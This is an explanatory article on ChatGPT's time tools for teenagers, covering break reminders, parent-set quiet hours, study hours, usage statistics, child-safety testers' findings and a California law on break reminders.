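# ChatGPT break reminders and parent-set time limits for teen users

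## What OpenAI announced in July 2026

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT, accepts users from the age of 13 and gives those under 18 a version with extra protections. On 16 July 2026, the company described those protections and argued for letting teenagers use ChatGPT in a post titled *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). The tools in the post include break reminders, which suggest a pause after long use and which users can dismiss. They also include quiet hours, which are scheduled times, set by a parent, when a teenager cannot use ChatGPT.

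In July 2026, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's break reminders for teens but not the parent-set time limits. It said that teens who spend "extended time" in ChatGPT would now get reminders more often, but did not give the old or new interval.

OpenAI also added two features for parents. Both require a linked account, meaning a teen's account that the teen and a parent or guardian have agreed to connect so that the adult can manage some of its settings. The parent can now set new chats to start in study mode, in which ChatGPT takes a student through a problem with questions and worked steps instead of giving the answer. OpenAI will also notify the parent if it deactivates the linked account for breaking its rules on violent threats or acts of violence. The company had announced both additions three days earlier, in an update to *Esittelyssä käytönvalvonta* (2025), the Finnish edition of its post introducing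 parental controls.

The other parental tools in the July post had been available since September 2025. They let parents set quiet hours, turn off voice mode, remove image generation and receive alerts about possible self-harm. The headline of Priyadarshini (2026), *ChatGPT will now remind teens to take breaks*, suggests that the reminders themselves were new, but any ChatGPT user could have seen them for almost a year. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, led with the notices about violence instead.

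Most of the post is an argument for access. OpenAI compared keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood with asking an earlier generation to stay away from the internet and search engines until 18, and argued that such a ban would leave them less prepared for a technology that will shape their lives. It said access has to come with protections designed for their age. OpenAI offered little evidence. It cited a student who credits ChatGPT with helping her to the top of her class, and "promising gains" from an early evaluation of tools like study mode, without giving numbers. The internet comparison is also a response only to people who oppose all teenage use. The reminders are OpenAI's response to parents who accept some use but worry about three hours of it on a school night. The company described them as a way to build balanced habits while leaving teens free to use AI for learning and creative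 work. A message that teens can dismiss suits that aim much better than a limit does.

### "Time limits" and the four kinds of time tool

Parents can block a teen's access to ChatGPT during scheduled quiet hours, but they cannot set a daily time limit, and OpenAI did not announce one in July. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's current help page, lists eleven settings for linked accounts. Only two of them, quiet hours and study hours, run on a schedule. Study hours, which OpenAI added in August, make new chats start in study mode during set times but do not block access.

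Quiet hours are nonetheless sometimes called "time limits", partly because OpenAI uses the phrase itself. Its page for parents, *Shape how ChatGPT works for your family*, says that linking accounts lets them "set time limits". Journalists used the same words when the controls came out in September 2025. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* mentions "time limits" in its summary and quiet hours in its detailed list, while The Decoder's *OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT for teens* replaces quiet hours in OpenAI's list with "time limits". The phrase is defensible, since blocking ChatGPT overnight is a kind of limit, but it may lead parents to expect a daily quota, which the controls don't include.

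Other companies and some governments do set quotas, so it helps to name the tools separately. Nearly all the tools discussed below fall into four kinds.

| Kind of tool | How it works | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Suggests a pause; the user can dismiss it and carry on | A watch buzzes after an hour of sitting, and its wearer stays in the chair |
| Soft limit | Interrupts use after a set amount of time; the young user can dismiss or extend it without an adult | An alarm clock with a snooze button |
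| Scheduled block | Shuts off access between set times | A home router that cuts a child's laptop off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Hard cap | Ends use after a set amount of time; the young user cannot extend it | A library computer that logs a child off after an hour, with extra time only from the librarian |

ChatGPT offers teenagers and their parents a reminder and a scheduled block. It has no soft limit and no hard cap.

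Quiet hours restrict when a teen can use ChatGPT, but not for how long. If a parent sets them from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., the teen can still spend the other fifteen hours in ChatGPT, and no setting will prevent that. A one-hour daily cap would limit total use but would let the teen spend that hour at 3 a.m. Which limit a family needs depends on whether the problem is lost sleep or total use.

### From August 2025 to August 2026

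OpenAI built its time tools for teenagers over about a year:

- On 4 August 2025 it began showing break reminders to all users, adults included, during long sessions. In the post that introduced them, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company wrote that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", and also that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly.
- On 29 September 2025 it released parental controls, with quiet hours among them. Thirteen days earlier, in *Building towards age prediction* (2025), it had called the same tool "blackout hours".
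- On 20 January 2026 it announced the rollout of age prediction, an automated estimate of whether a user is under 18.
- On 16 July 2026 it made the reminders more frequent for teens.
- On 18 August 2026 it gathered the protections under one name in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) and added study hours. A CNN report carried as ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) put the trigger for a reminder at 90 minutes of activity within three hours.

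OpenAI uses age prediction to decide who counts as a teen when the stated birthdate is wrong. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model combines the user's stated age with how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, and patterns of use over time. If the model is unsure, OpenAI applies the teen settings. An adult wrongly given those settings can regain full access by taking a selfie for Persona, an identity-verification company. The January post gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how often the model mistakes adults for teens or teens for adults.

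The age estimate affects the two time tools differently. A 15-year-old who signed up with an adult's birthdate should get the teen reminders once the system correctly estimates their age, whether or not a parent knows the account exists. Parental quiet hours require a parent to know about the account and the teen to agree to link it.

OpenAI announced these changes while defending itself in court over harm to young people. Several families have sued, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to or encouraged their children's suicides, which the company disputes. In April 2026, seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June, accusing the company of getting minors addicted to a tool with "no parental oversight".

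After the August launch, outside child safety experts told Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, that OpenAI must first prove it can be trusted.

### How many US teenagers use chatbots, and for how long

The most detailed figures on how often teens use chatbots come from *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) by Pew Research Center, a US survey organisation. Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025 and weighted the answers to represent teens who live with their parents. Of these teens, 64% use chatbots. About three in ten use one every day, and 16% of all teens use one several times a day or almost constantly. ChatGPT is the most widely used, at 59% of teens, compared with 23% for Google's Gemini.

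Daily chatbot use is more common among teens aged 15 to 17 (31%) than among 13- and 14-year-olds (24%). It is also more common among Black and Hispanic teens, at about a third of each group, than among White teens (22%). More teens still use older platforms daily, with 61% visiting TikTok and roughly three-quarters visiting YouTube.

A newer survey suggests that more teens now use AI. In October 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that studies children's media, published a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Its research director reported in Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) that 77% of teens have used AI in their free time and 47% do so at least weekly. Pew's figure of 64% was not limited to free time, so comparing the two gives only a rough estimate of growth.

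OpenAI wrote in the July post that in a given week almost nine in ten of its teenage users turn to ChatGPT for "learning, information, skill-building, or productivity", and it based its case for access on that figure. The figure measures how many teenagers use ChatGPT for these purposes, not how much time they spend on them. A boy who asks for help with one equation on Monday and then spends twelve hours that week chatting to pass the time counts the same as a girl who opens ChatGPT only to revise for a chemistry test. The categories are also broad, since "information" could include football scores and song lyrics. OpenAI gave no matching share for entertainment or companionship, and no breakdown of minutes by purpose, which readers would need to judge whether long sessions are mostly study.

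Pew's survey data make OpenAI's claim believable, but they also show that many of the same teenagers use chatbots for fun. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in February that 57% of US teens had used chatbots to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun or entertainment. Since 64% use chatbots at all, roughly nine in ten users have looked something up, which is close to OpenAI's figure, and nearly three in four have used a chatbot for fun. The match with OpenAI's figure is loose because Pew asked about any use ever, while OpenAI counted a single week.

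The Common Sense census comes closest to measuring how long teens spend on ChatGPT. Teens who had used AI the day before the survey spent about an hour on it that day, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute. That hour covers every AI chatbot they used, but it may leave out homework because the survey concerns free time. Few teen users seem devoted to AI, and 11% say they enjoy it "a lot". Only 4% of the young people surveyed named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, while 32% of teens named YouTube.

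An hour spread over a day is well short of the 90 minutes within three hours that reportedly triggers a reminder. If the census figure is about right for ChatGPT, a teenager would not see a reminder on a typical day of use, and the reminders would mainly reach a minority of heavier users. The size of that minority can't be determined from an average.

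## ChatGPT's break reminders

The break reminder OpenAI introduced in August 2025 is a small pop-up window. In OpenAI's published sample, the heading is "Just checking in" and the text below reads "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". According to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, users must select "Keep chatting" to continue the conversation.

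Neither button's label says that it closes the chat, and OpenAI did not explain whether "This was helpful" ends the session or only records an opinion. Users who want to stop can close the app, but dismissing the reminder takes about a second, so a student halfway through an essay at 11 p.m. can tap once and keep typing. OpenAI did not mention a waiting period or a message to a parent.

In 2025, OpenAI did not specify an interval for ChatGPT's break reminders. It said they would appear "during long sessions" and that it would "keep tuning when and how they show up".

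### When a teenager sees one

OpenAI made the reminders more frequent for teens in July 2026 but again gave no interval, so outsiders could not tell how much had changed. The only available figure is from August, when CNN reported that 90 minutes of activity within a three-hour window triggers a reminder. CNN probably got the figure from OpenAI, since it listed the reminder among the features the company was launching that day.

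OpenAI's own pages are vaguer about when break reminders appear. Its August announcement mentions the reminders but gives no trigger. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens*, published the same day, gives no number either, but adds that some reminders tell teens they are interacting with AI. OpenAI's current help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, lists reminders that "may encourage breaks". Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* quotes the welcome screen for new teen users, which says ChatGPT "may remind you to take a break when helpful". The words "when helpful" suggest the trigger is not simply a 90-minute timer. CNN's figure may still be right, but OpenAI could change the trigger without editing any of these pages.

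They also leave out how often the reminder repeats, whether voice conversations count towards the 90 minutes, and how a reminder would reach a teen who is talking to ChatGPT with the phone in a pocket. They don't define activity, which could mean sending messages or just having the app open. The repeat interval probably matters most. If OpenAI restarts the count after each reminder, a teen who chats for three hours without a pause gets two, at 90 minutes and at three hours. If it repeats the reminder every 15 minutes after the first, the same teen gets seven. CNN's description fits both designs, which would feel very different to use. Some laws set the longest gap allowed between reminders to minors, but a company can remind them more often.

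Who sees a reminder also depends on how the three-hour window works. The simplest reading is a rolling window, in which ChatGPT shows a reminder once a user has spent 90 minutes on it in the previous three hours. Under this reading, a teen who chats from 4:00 to 4:50 and again from 5:30 to 6:10 would see the reminder at 6:10, because both sessions fall within the previous three hours and together last 90 minutes.

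OpenAI has not confirmed that the three-hour window is a rolling one. ChatGPT could instead divide the day into fixed three-hour blocks, such as 3:00 to 6:00 and 6:00 to 9:00, and restart the count in each. The same teen would then have 80 minutes in one block and 10 in the next, and would see no reminder. The table compares the two readings.

| Pattern of use | Total | Rolling window | Fixed blocks |
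|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 to 4:50, then 5:30 to 6:10 | 90 minutes | Reminder at 6:10 | No reminder |
| 4:31 to 7:29 without a pause | 178 minutes | Reminder at 6:01 | No reminder |
| The first 80 minutes of every three hours, for 15 hours | 400 minutes | No reminder | No reminder |

The reported trigger detects long sessions, so it can miss heavy use spread across many short ones. A teen on the schedule in the last row spends six hours and 40 minutes in ChatGPT and never sees a reminder, because no three-hour stretch contains more than 80 minutes of use. Few people would follow that schedule exactly, but someone who uses ChatGPT for 25 minutes of every waking hour still reaches only 75 minutes in any three hours, and more than six hours in a day.

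### How many teenagers reach 90 minutes

OpenAI began sharing results from its teen version on 7 October 2026, in a post titled *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Reuters reported the company's first figures on teen use the same day, in a story Geo News carried as *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). By OpenAI's count, teens average less than 15 minutes a day, and under 2% use ChatGPT for more than three hours straight.

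A teen needs at least 90 minutes of use to trigger a reminder, six times the daily average of 15 minutes. If one teen in six used ChatGPT for exactly 90 minutes and the other five never opened it, the average would already be 15 minutes. Since the other five do use it, the share of teens who reach the trigger on a typical day must be well below one in six, leaving aside sessions that run past midnight.

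The 2% figure sets a lower bound on the share of teens who reach the 90-minute trigger, since everyone who chats for three hours straight passes 90 minutes first. The Reuters story does not say what period the figure covers, and 2% of teens on a given day would mean far more long sessions than 2% over a month. A reasonable guess, though only a guess, is that a few percent of teens reach the trigger each day. Even 2% of a million teen users is 20,000 people.

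Outside data also suggest that long use is rare. Contemporary Pediatrics (2026) reported on a study of generative AI apps on young people's devices, in which 78.8% of those who used any such app used ChatGPT. Users spent an average of 2.37 minutes a day on these apps, with a median of 0.18 minutes, or about 11 seconds. These numbers are a poor guide to teenagers' use, because the study included young children and may have missed ChatGPT use in a school laptop's browser. The gap between the average and the median is more informative. Half of the users spent 11 seconds a day or less, so the other half accounted for at least 96% of the total time.

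The Common Sense census figure of an hour a day looks quite different, but it is based on young people's own estimates and leaves out anyone who did not use AI that day. For example, a teen who spends an hour in ChatGPT every fourth day averages 15 minutes a day.

Uneven use of this kind also makes it hard to estimate how many teens will ever see a reminder. Suppose 3% reach the trigger on any given day. If they are the same teens every day, only 3% see a reminder over a month. If instead every teen has an independent 3% chance each day, about 60% see at least one in 30 days. Real use must fall between these two cases, with some teens chatting for hours every night and many others doing so only once, the evening before an exam. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the share of teens who see a reminder each month.

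OpenAI's figures may also miss some teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts with adult ages and used them repeatedly over many days. None were moved to the teen version, even after the testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. A real 13-year-old on such an account would get whatever reminders adults get, and would presumably be missing from OpenAI's statistics on teens. It is hard to know whether this raises or lowers the average.

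### OpenAI's aim and its control of the reminder

OpenAI introduced the reminder while explaining its broader goals for ChatGPT. In August 2025 it wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users accomplish what they came to do. It treats return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, and it expects people who find it useful to "subscribe for the long haul".

A break reminder is compatible with those goals. A teen who stops at 6:10 and comes back at 8:00 has taken a break and made a return visit, so OpenAI loses very little by suggesting the pause. Return visits are a better measure than minutes for a tool that people use to get things done, but they don't distinguish usefulness from habit. A girl who opens ChatGPT every morning to practise French vocabulary and a boy who can't get through a lunch break without it both count as daily users.

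The main objection is that OpenAI designs the reminders, decides when they appear and judges whether they work, while also earning money from people who keep using ChatGPT. In 2025 it said reminders should "feel natural and helpful", a standard they could meet even if no one ever took a break. If teens found the pop-up annoying, OpenAI would have a commercial reason to show it less, and outsiders would struggle to tell because the company has not published the interval. At the launch, 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* raised a version of this objection, expressing doubt that the prompts would be effective "without seeing actual data" and suggesting that they gave OpenAI some cover from criticism.

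Demand for outside evidence grew when the teen version came out. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky asked for more transparency and external testing of age detection and parent alerts. The request makes just as much sense for break reminders. Their colleagues at the Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts through ChatGPT before and after the launch, then rated it an unacceptable risk for under-18s. The executive summary covers parent alerts, crisis referrals and study tools, but not break reminders. This kind of testing may not suit reminders. A tester can check a refusal with one prompt, but has to stay active for an hour and a half to see whether a reminder appears, and longer to see when it repeats.

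OpenAI's reply has come mostly from Lauren Jonas, who leads its work on young users. Jonas told Semafor that "AI is not social media" (*AI companies move to protect teens*, 2026). She added that teens mainly use the company's tools for schoolwork and that OpenAI wants to avoid the mistakes of earlier companies. If that is right, OpenAI has less reason than a video app to keep teens on its product, and a long session may be spent on revision. Jonas also told Axios that without a safe version, teens are "going to go to a less safe model experience".

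Jonas was defending the teen version as a whole, but the second argument also applies to the design of the reminder. If ChatGPT shuts a teen out after 90 minutes, the teen can open another chatbot, perhaps one with weaker protections. A teen who dismisses a pop-up keeps using ChatGPT under OpenAI's safeguards. This is a decent reason to prefer a reminder to a forced stop, but it doesn't justify leaving the trigger and the repeat interval out of the help page, because no teen will switch to another chatbot over the publication of those details.

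### Whether teenagers stop after a reminder

OpenAI has published one result. In nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes, Geo News reported. This is more information than the company had given before, and it rules out the possibility that almost everyone taps "Keep chatting" and continues for another hour.

OpenAI's figure does not measure how many teens stopped because of the reminder, since some would have stopped within the same five minutes anyway. The Reuters story mentions no comparison with similar chats that had no reminder, and any estimate of the reminder's effect depends heavily on that comparison. Suppose that teens still chatting after 90 minutes have the same chance of stopping in each minute that follows. If half of them would normally stop within five minutes, the reminder changed nothing.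 If it would normally take 30 minutes for half of them to stop, only about 11% would have stopped in the first five, and the reminder accounts for most of OpenAI's figure.

The wording is unclear in other ways. A teen who finishes one chat and starts another has ended a chat without leaving ChatGPT. "Took a break" could mean a few minutes or a whole evening, since the story gives no minimum length.

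Counting conversations instead of people may also make the reminders look more effective than they are for the heaviest users, who see the most of them. For example, if nine of ten teens see one reminder each and stop, while the tenth sees nine over a week and dismisses them all, half of the 18 conversations end after a reminder, as in OpenAI's figure. Ninety percent of the teens respond to the reminder, but the one who never does spends the most time in ChatGPT. A reminder for heavy users has to work on them, though whether long use harms this teen is a separate question.

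OpenAI could answer most of this from its own records by publishing:

- the share of teens who see at least one reminder in a month, and how many reminders each of them sees;
- the share who stop after a reminder, next to the share who stop at the same point without one;
- how long they stay away, and how many just start a new chat;
- the change in their total minutes over the following day and week;
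- all of these results separately for the heaviest users.

Finding out what teens would do without a reminder would take a simple experiment. For a month, OpenAI could show the reminder at 90 minutes to a random half of teens and at 120 minutes to the rest, then compare how many in each group were still chatting at 95 minutes and how long each group spent in ChatGPT that week. Researchers have run trials of reminders in other apps. The second group would lose little by getting the reminder half an hour later, and OpenAI already adjusts the timing as it sees fit.

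## Quiet hours, the time limit parents can set on ChatGPT

Teens cannot dismiss quiet hours the way they can dismiss a break reminder, but quiet hours apply only if a family chooses to use them. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing parental controls* (2025), described all the settings as "optional and flexible".

### Setting up a schedule

Parent and teen each need their own ChatGPT account. OpenAI sets out the rest on its current help page:

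1. The parent opens Settings, selects "Parental controls" and then "Add family member", and enters the teen's phone number or email address. A teen can start the process instead by selecting "Invite a parent" in the same menu.
2. The other person accepts the invitation.
3. The parent selects the teen's name under "Family members" and turns on quiet hours.
4. The parent chooses a start time and an end time, and can add further blocks.

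Quiet hours are off by default, so linking a parent's account to a teen's does not by itself limit the teen's time. Linking does turn on other features, such as safety alerts.

Teens can see an active schedule but can't change it. Quiet hours block all of ChatGPT, including ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. Parents can change some other controls by asking ChatGPT, but they have to manage quiet hours in the settings menu. The help page doesn't mention a separate weekend schedule, so a family that wants a later cutoff on Fridays may have to change the schedule by hand each week.

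A teen can link to only one adult at a time, though an adult can link to several teens. If a teen's parents live apart, only one of them controls the quiet hours, even on nights the teen spends at the other's home.

Linking accounts does not let parents read a teen's conversations or watch activity as it happens. OpenAI's safety alerts describe the type of concern but don't include the chat. The help page doesn't mention a report of time spent either, so a parent who suspects that a son is chatting at midnight can't use ChatGPT to confirm it before setting a block, or to find out afterwards whether his total use fell. The parent has to ask him or check the phone's record of app use.

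### What a nine-hour block leaves open

An overnight block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. leaves use unlimited for the other 105 hours of the week. A teen who used to chat for 40 minutes at 11 p.m. can do so at 9 p.m. instead.

Parents who want to restrict total use can add blocks, as in this example:

| Blocks | Hours blocked | Hours left open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 9 | 15 |
| The same, plus 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. for school | 16 | 8 |
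| The same, plus 6 p.m. to 7 p.m. for dinner | 17 | 7 |
| Everything except 5 p.m. to 6 p.m. | 23 | 1 |

The schedule in the last row comes close to a one-hour daily cap, since it makes ChatGPT available for only one hour a day. But the teen has to use that hour between five and six, so a boy whose football practice ends at six gets no time at all. A true cap would let him use his hour after dinner. Few parents are likely to set such a schedule, and if they do, their teen will probably complain the first time an essay is due.

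Outside quiet hours, the break reminder is the only time tool left, and it may miss more long sessions than CNN's description suggested. The Youth AI Safety Institute's October assessment covers reminders in its full version but not in its summary. Testers sent nearly 2,000 prompts after the August launch and saw two reminders. Both appeared partway through single conversations of more than 150 messages, which the institute equated to about an hour and a half. None appeared in three-hour sessions of close to 400 prompts spread across several chats.

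The institute concluded that reminders seem to track the length of one chat rather than total time in the app. If so, a teen who opens a new chat for each school subject could use ChatGPT all evening without seeing a reminder. Two reminders are weak evidence for any rule, and testers who send prompts quickly may not trigger reminders as an ordinary user would. But the three-hour sessions are hard to reconcile with a timer that adds up 90 minutes of activity across chats.

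### Study hours are not a limit

Parents can easily confuse quiet hours with study hours, which are in the same menu. Study hours only change how new chats start, so a teen can still spend the whole period chatting about things other than schoolwork. They don't affect chats in projects, which group related work, or in GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT.

A teen can also leave study mode during study hours. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that this takes one small edit to a message in each chat and requires no confirmation. After testers left study mode, ChatGPT completed every assignment they gave it. Even when testers stayed in study mode, a pop-up with the option "Show me the answer" appeared in 43% of responses on a 13-year-old's account with study hours on.

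*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had deliberately made study hours easy to leave, after consulting teens and education experts. This is reasonable for homework, because a student who has worked through nine equations and wants to check the tenth shouldn't have to wait until study hours end. The institute also acknowledged that OpenAI's help pages accurately describe the feature as a choice about how new chats start. A parent who reads only the name could still expect something stricter.

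Teens can set study hours for themselves, as Axios reported at the August launch, but it is less clear whether they can set quiet hours. The Youth AI Safety Institute wrote that teens without a linked parent "must set Study Hours and Quiet Hours themselves", which implies that they can. OpenAI gives instructions only for a parent, starting from the teen's name in the parent's list of family members. The institute tested unlinked teen accounts, so its statement is some evidence, but OpenAI's own instructions are the safer guide. A block that a teen sets alone would be much weaker anyway, because the teen could presumably remove it at any time.

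### Where the block stops applying

Either the parent or the teen can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teen does it, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the teen's settings or receive safety alerts. Axios' *How OpenAI's new ChatGPT parental controls work* described this at the 2025 launch as ending adult oversight. The parent can send a new invitation, but the teen has to accept it to restore the link. Because of the notice, a teen can't drop the quiet hours schedule without the parent finding out and having a reason to ask why.

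Quiet hours also apply only to the linked account, so they don't affect what the teen does outside it. Experts in Consumer Reports' *How to Use ChatGPT's Parental Controls* gave this as one reason the controls are not hard to get around. Quiet hours don't block other companies' chatbots either. A parent who wants the same cutoff time for everything on a phone needs a control on the phone itself.

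The link between the parent's and teen's accounts ends automatically once OpenAI identifies the teen as 18 or older. OpenAI notifies both of them and removes the controls, including quiet hours. If this happens too early, the teen can correct the mistake by verifying their age. The correction therefore depends on the teen, who may be in no hurry to have the time limit restored.

### What testers found

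Child-safety groups have tested ChatGPT's parental controls several times. The most detailed finding on quiet hours dates from 7 October 2026 and comes from the Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran tests before the launch of the teen version (13 July to 17 August) and after it (25 August to 28 September). During quiet hours, testers could not open a chat and saw a message that the parent had set quiet hours. They also found a workaround, judged that teens could "easily" bypass the block, and recommended a change that would prevent this.

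One successful workaround proves that the gap exists, but it doesn't show how many teens will find it or use it. Quiet hours should still stop a 13-year-old who opens ChatGPT at 10:15 p.m. out of habit, though they are much less likely to stop a 16-year-old who has decided to keep chatting. The institute's proposed fix looks modest, so the weakness lies more in how OpenAI built quiet hours than in scheduled blocks in general.

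OpenAI disputed the assessment, saying that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). That objection doesn't explain the quiet-hours result, because that control was already active. The app had shut on schedule before the testers got around the block. In the replies that Fried reported, OpenAI defended its parental alerts, age prediction, crisis referrals and study hours, but did not mention the quiet-hours workaround.

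The objection is stronger against the Youth AI Safety Institute's findings on alerts. Testers used more than a dozen newly linked accounts to hold conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, some of them an hour long, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI said alerts can be sent only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it updated a help page to say so. The institute checked its records and found that some of the accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. The lack of alerts for the accounts linked longer still counts against OpenAI, though the institute did not say how many of these there were.

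Accounts that testers used for weeks did produce alerts. Before the August launch, two alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, two arrived within an hour of testing on those topics, the target that OpenAI's Lauren Jonas gave in Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen*. Four alerts are too few to establish that delays are getting shorter.

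The institute's overall rating of "Unacceptable Risk" rests mainly on how ChatGPT handles teens in crisis. The institute weighs each harm by severity and likelihood instead of averaging the scores, so a failure in crisis support can decide the rating. For a parent who only wants ChatGPT off at night, the finding on quiet hours is more relevant than the overall rating.

Common Sense Media (2025) had already rated ChatGPT "High Risk" for teens on 23 October 2025, less than a month after the controls came out. It said the new features were meaningful progress, but its testers often received self-harm alerts more than 24 hours late. It also said that the controls work only if parents know about them, take the time to link accounts and get the teen's permission, and that determined teens could still get around them. Three weeks later, it rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support.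 The 2026 assessment combined these two areas and added new tests, so the worse overall label does not prove that ChatGPT became less safe.

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a US nonprofit, tested the controls with a simulated teen account. Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls* reported problems with age checks, risky content, purchases made in chats and delayed enforcement. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) dated the test to November 2025 and warned that the test can't show how the current version performs. Delayed enforcement matters most for a time limit, and OpenAI still warns that some changes to parental controls may not take effect immediately. A parent who sets a 10 p.m. block at 9:55 may want to check that it has worked.

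Both groups have ties to OpenAI. Common Sense Media receives money from the company, as ABC News noted, and helped advise it on the 2025 controls. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, discloses that it takes industry funding and says it keeps full editorial independence. OpenAI joined FOSI in 2026, after Zhu's test. These ties are unlikely to have softened a report that recommends OpenAI keep every teenager off its main product.

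### How many families use quiet hours

No one outside OpenAI knows how many families use quiet hours. In August 2026, Torney and Radesky listed the number of linked accounts among the things they still did not know, and no figure appears to have come out since from OpenAI, a survey, a court filing or a hearing. That number would only set an upper limit on how many families use quiet hours, because linked accounts start with none scheduled.

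The nearest substitute is a survey of parental controls on phones (FOSI, 2026). In March and April, the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 2,000 parents and 2,000 children aged 10 to 17 in the United States and Australia. Among families with smartphones, 49% had parental controls on the device, and 68% had at least one household rule about its use. TikTok and Disney supported the research, and FOSI did not weight the answers to match the population.

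The share using quiet hours on ChatGPT is probably well below 49%. A phone control covers every app, so a parent doesn't need to know which ones a child uses. Many parents don't know their child uses chatbots. Only 27% of parents said their child had used generative AI in the past week, while 38% of children said they had. In a June survey by Common Sense Media (2026), more than four in ten children aged 9 to 17 said no parent or guardian had ever talked with them about AI safety.

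For a rough estimate, suppose that seven in ten parents of teen users know about the chatbot, half of those send an invitation, four in five invited teens accept, and half of the linked parents schedule quiet hours. Then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 14%, of families with teen users would have quiet hours scheduled. The first two numbers loosely follow FOSI's results and the other two are guesses, so the estimate could be far off. Use of Instagram's parental supervision, which also needs a teen's cooperation, would be a better guide than use of a phone setting.

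Quiet hours could still work for the families who choose them, even if few do. In FOSI's survey, between 81% and 86% of parents and children who used parental controls said they worked, depending on the control. But those families had chosen to use the controls and may differ from families that never did. OpenAI could remove most of this guesswork by publishing the share of teen accounts with a linked parent and the share with quiet hours on.

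### Whether a time limit should depend on parents

OpenAI defends its design by appealing to teens' trust. Jonas told Axios in 2025 that the company wanted to balance teens' privacy with giving parents enough information to act and start a conversation. Vidhya Ramalingam, who runs Moonshot, which works to prevent online violence, supported the alerts on similar grounds in OpenAI's July post, arguing that parents play a critical role in protecting teens and need the right information to do it. Stephen Balkam, FOSI's founder, told Consumer Reports that parents should keep talking with their children about AI and recommended a written family agreement on online behaviour.

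There is also a practical argument for asking teens to agree. A teen who helped choose the 10 p.m. cutoff has less reason to switch to another chatbot when ChatGPT becomes unavailable. Keeping chats private matters for the same reason, because a teen who expects a parent to read their questions about sex or depression may stop asking or ask elsewhere. The argument is plausible, but OpenAI has not published data on how often teens accept invitations or later unlink their accounts.

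Others argue that parents shouldn't have to do this work. Emily Cherkin, a Seattle mother of two teens who campaigns for more careful use of technology in schools, told Consumer Reports that "any illusion of control still puts the burden on parents". She wants companies to build safer products instead. Torney and Radesky made a related point, citing experience with social media. They said parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. But when the ChatGPT controls came out in 2025, Robbie Torney called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's announcement, provided that parents also set clear rules and stayed involved.

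Quiet hours also don't address why a teen wants to chat at midnight. Josh Golin, who directs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told Engadget that long-term memory is among the features most likely to make teens attached to ChatGPT. Engadget's guide recommends turning memory off and scheduling study hours after school, but it makes no recommendation on quiet hours. In 2025, Common Sense Media instead suggested that parents leave memory on, partly because it helps with long study projects and partly because it may help ChatGPT detect signs of distress across several chats. Parents therefore have to choose between two child-safety groups, which lends some support to Cherkin's complaint.

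The Youth AI Safety Institute proposed that OpenAI either extend some form of alert to teens without a linked parent or require a link before any teen can use ChatGPT. Requiring a link would solve the uptake problem, at least among teens who give their real age. But it would also shut out teens whose parents are absent or unwilling, and it would give an abusive parent control over when a child can use ChatGPT.

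OpenAI could reach more families by turning quiet hours on by default, without requiring a linked parent account. Its concern for privacy and consent justifies limiting what parents can see, but it doesn't explain why the schedule starts out empty. OpenAI already filters sensitive content on teen accounts without a parent's involvement. A default block from midnight to 6 a.m., which a linked parent could change, would reveal nothing about a teen's chats and would cover families who never open the settings menu. But it would also lock out a student finishing an essay at 12:30 a.m. or a teen seeking help at 2 a.m.

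## Laws that require chatbots to remind minors to take breaks

OpenAI decides when ChatGPT reminds teens to take a break, but a California law, SB 243, has set a minimum frequency since 1 January 2026. At least every three hours, a company that runs a "companion chatbot" must remind users it knows are minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. The law doesn't require the chat to stop, so a pop-up that a teen can dismiss immediately is enough.

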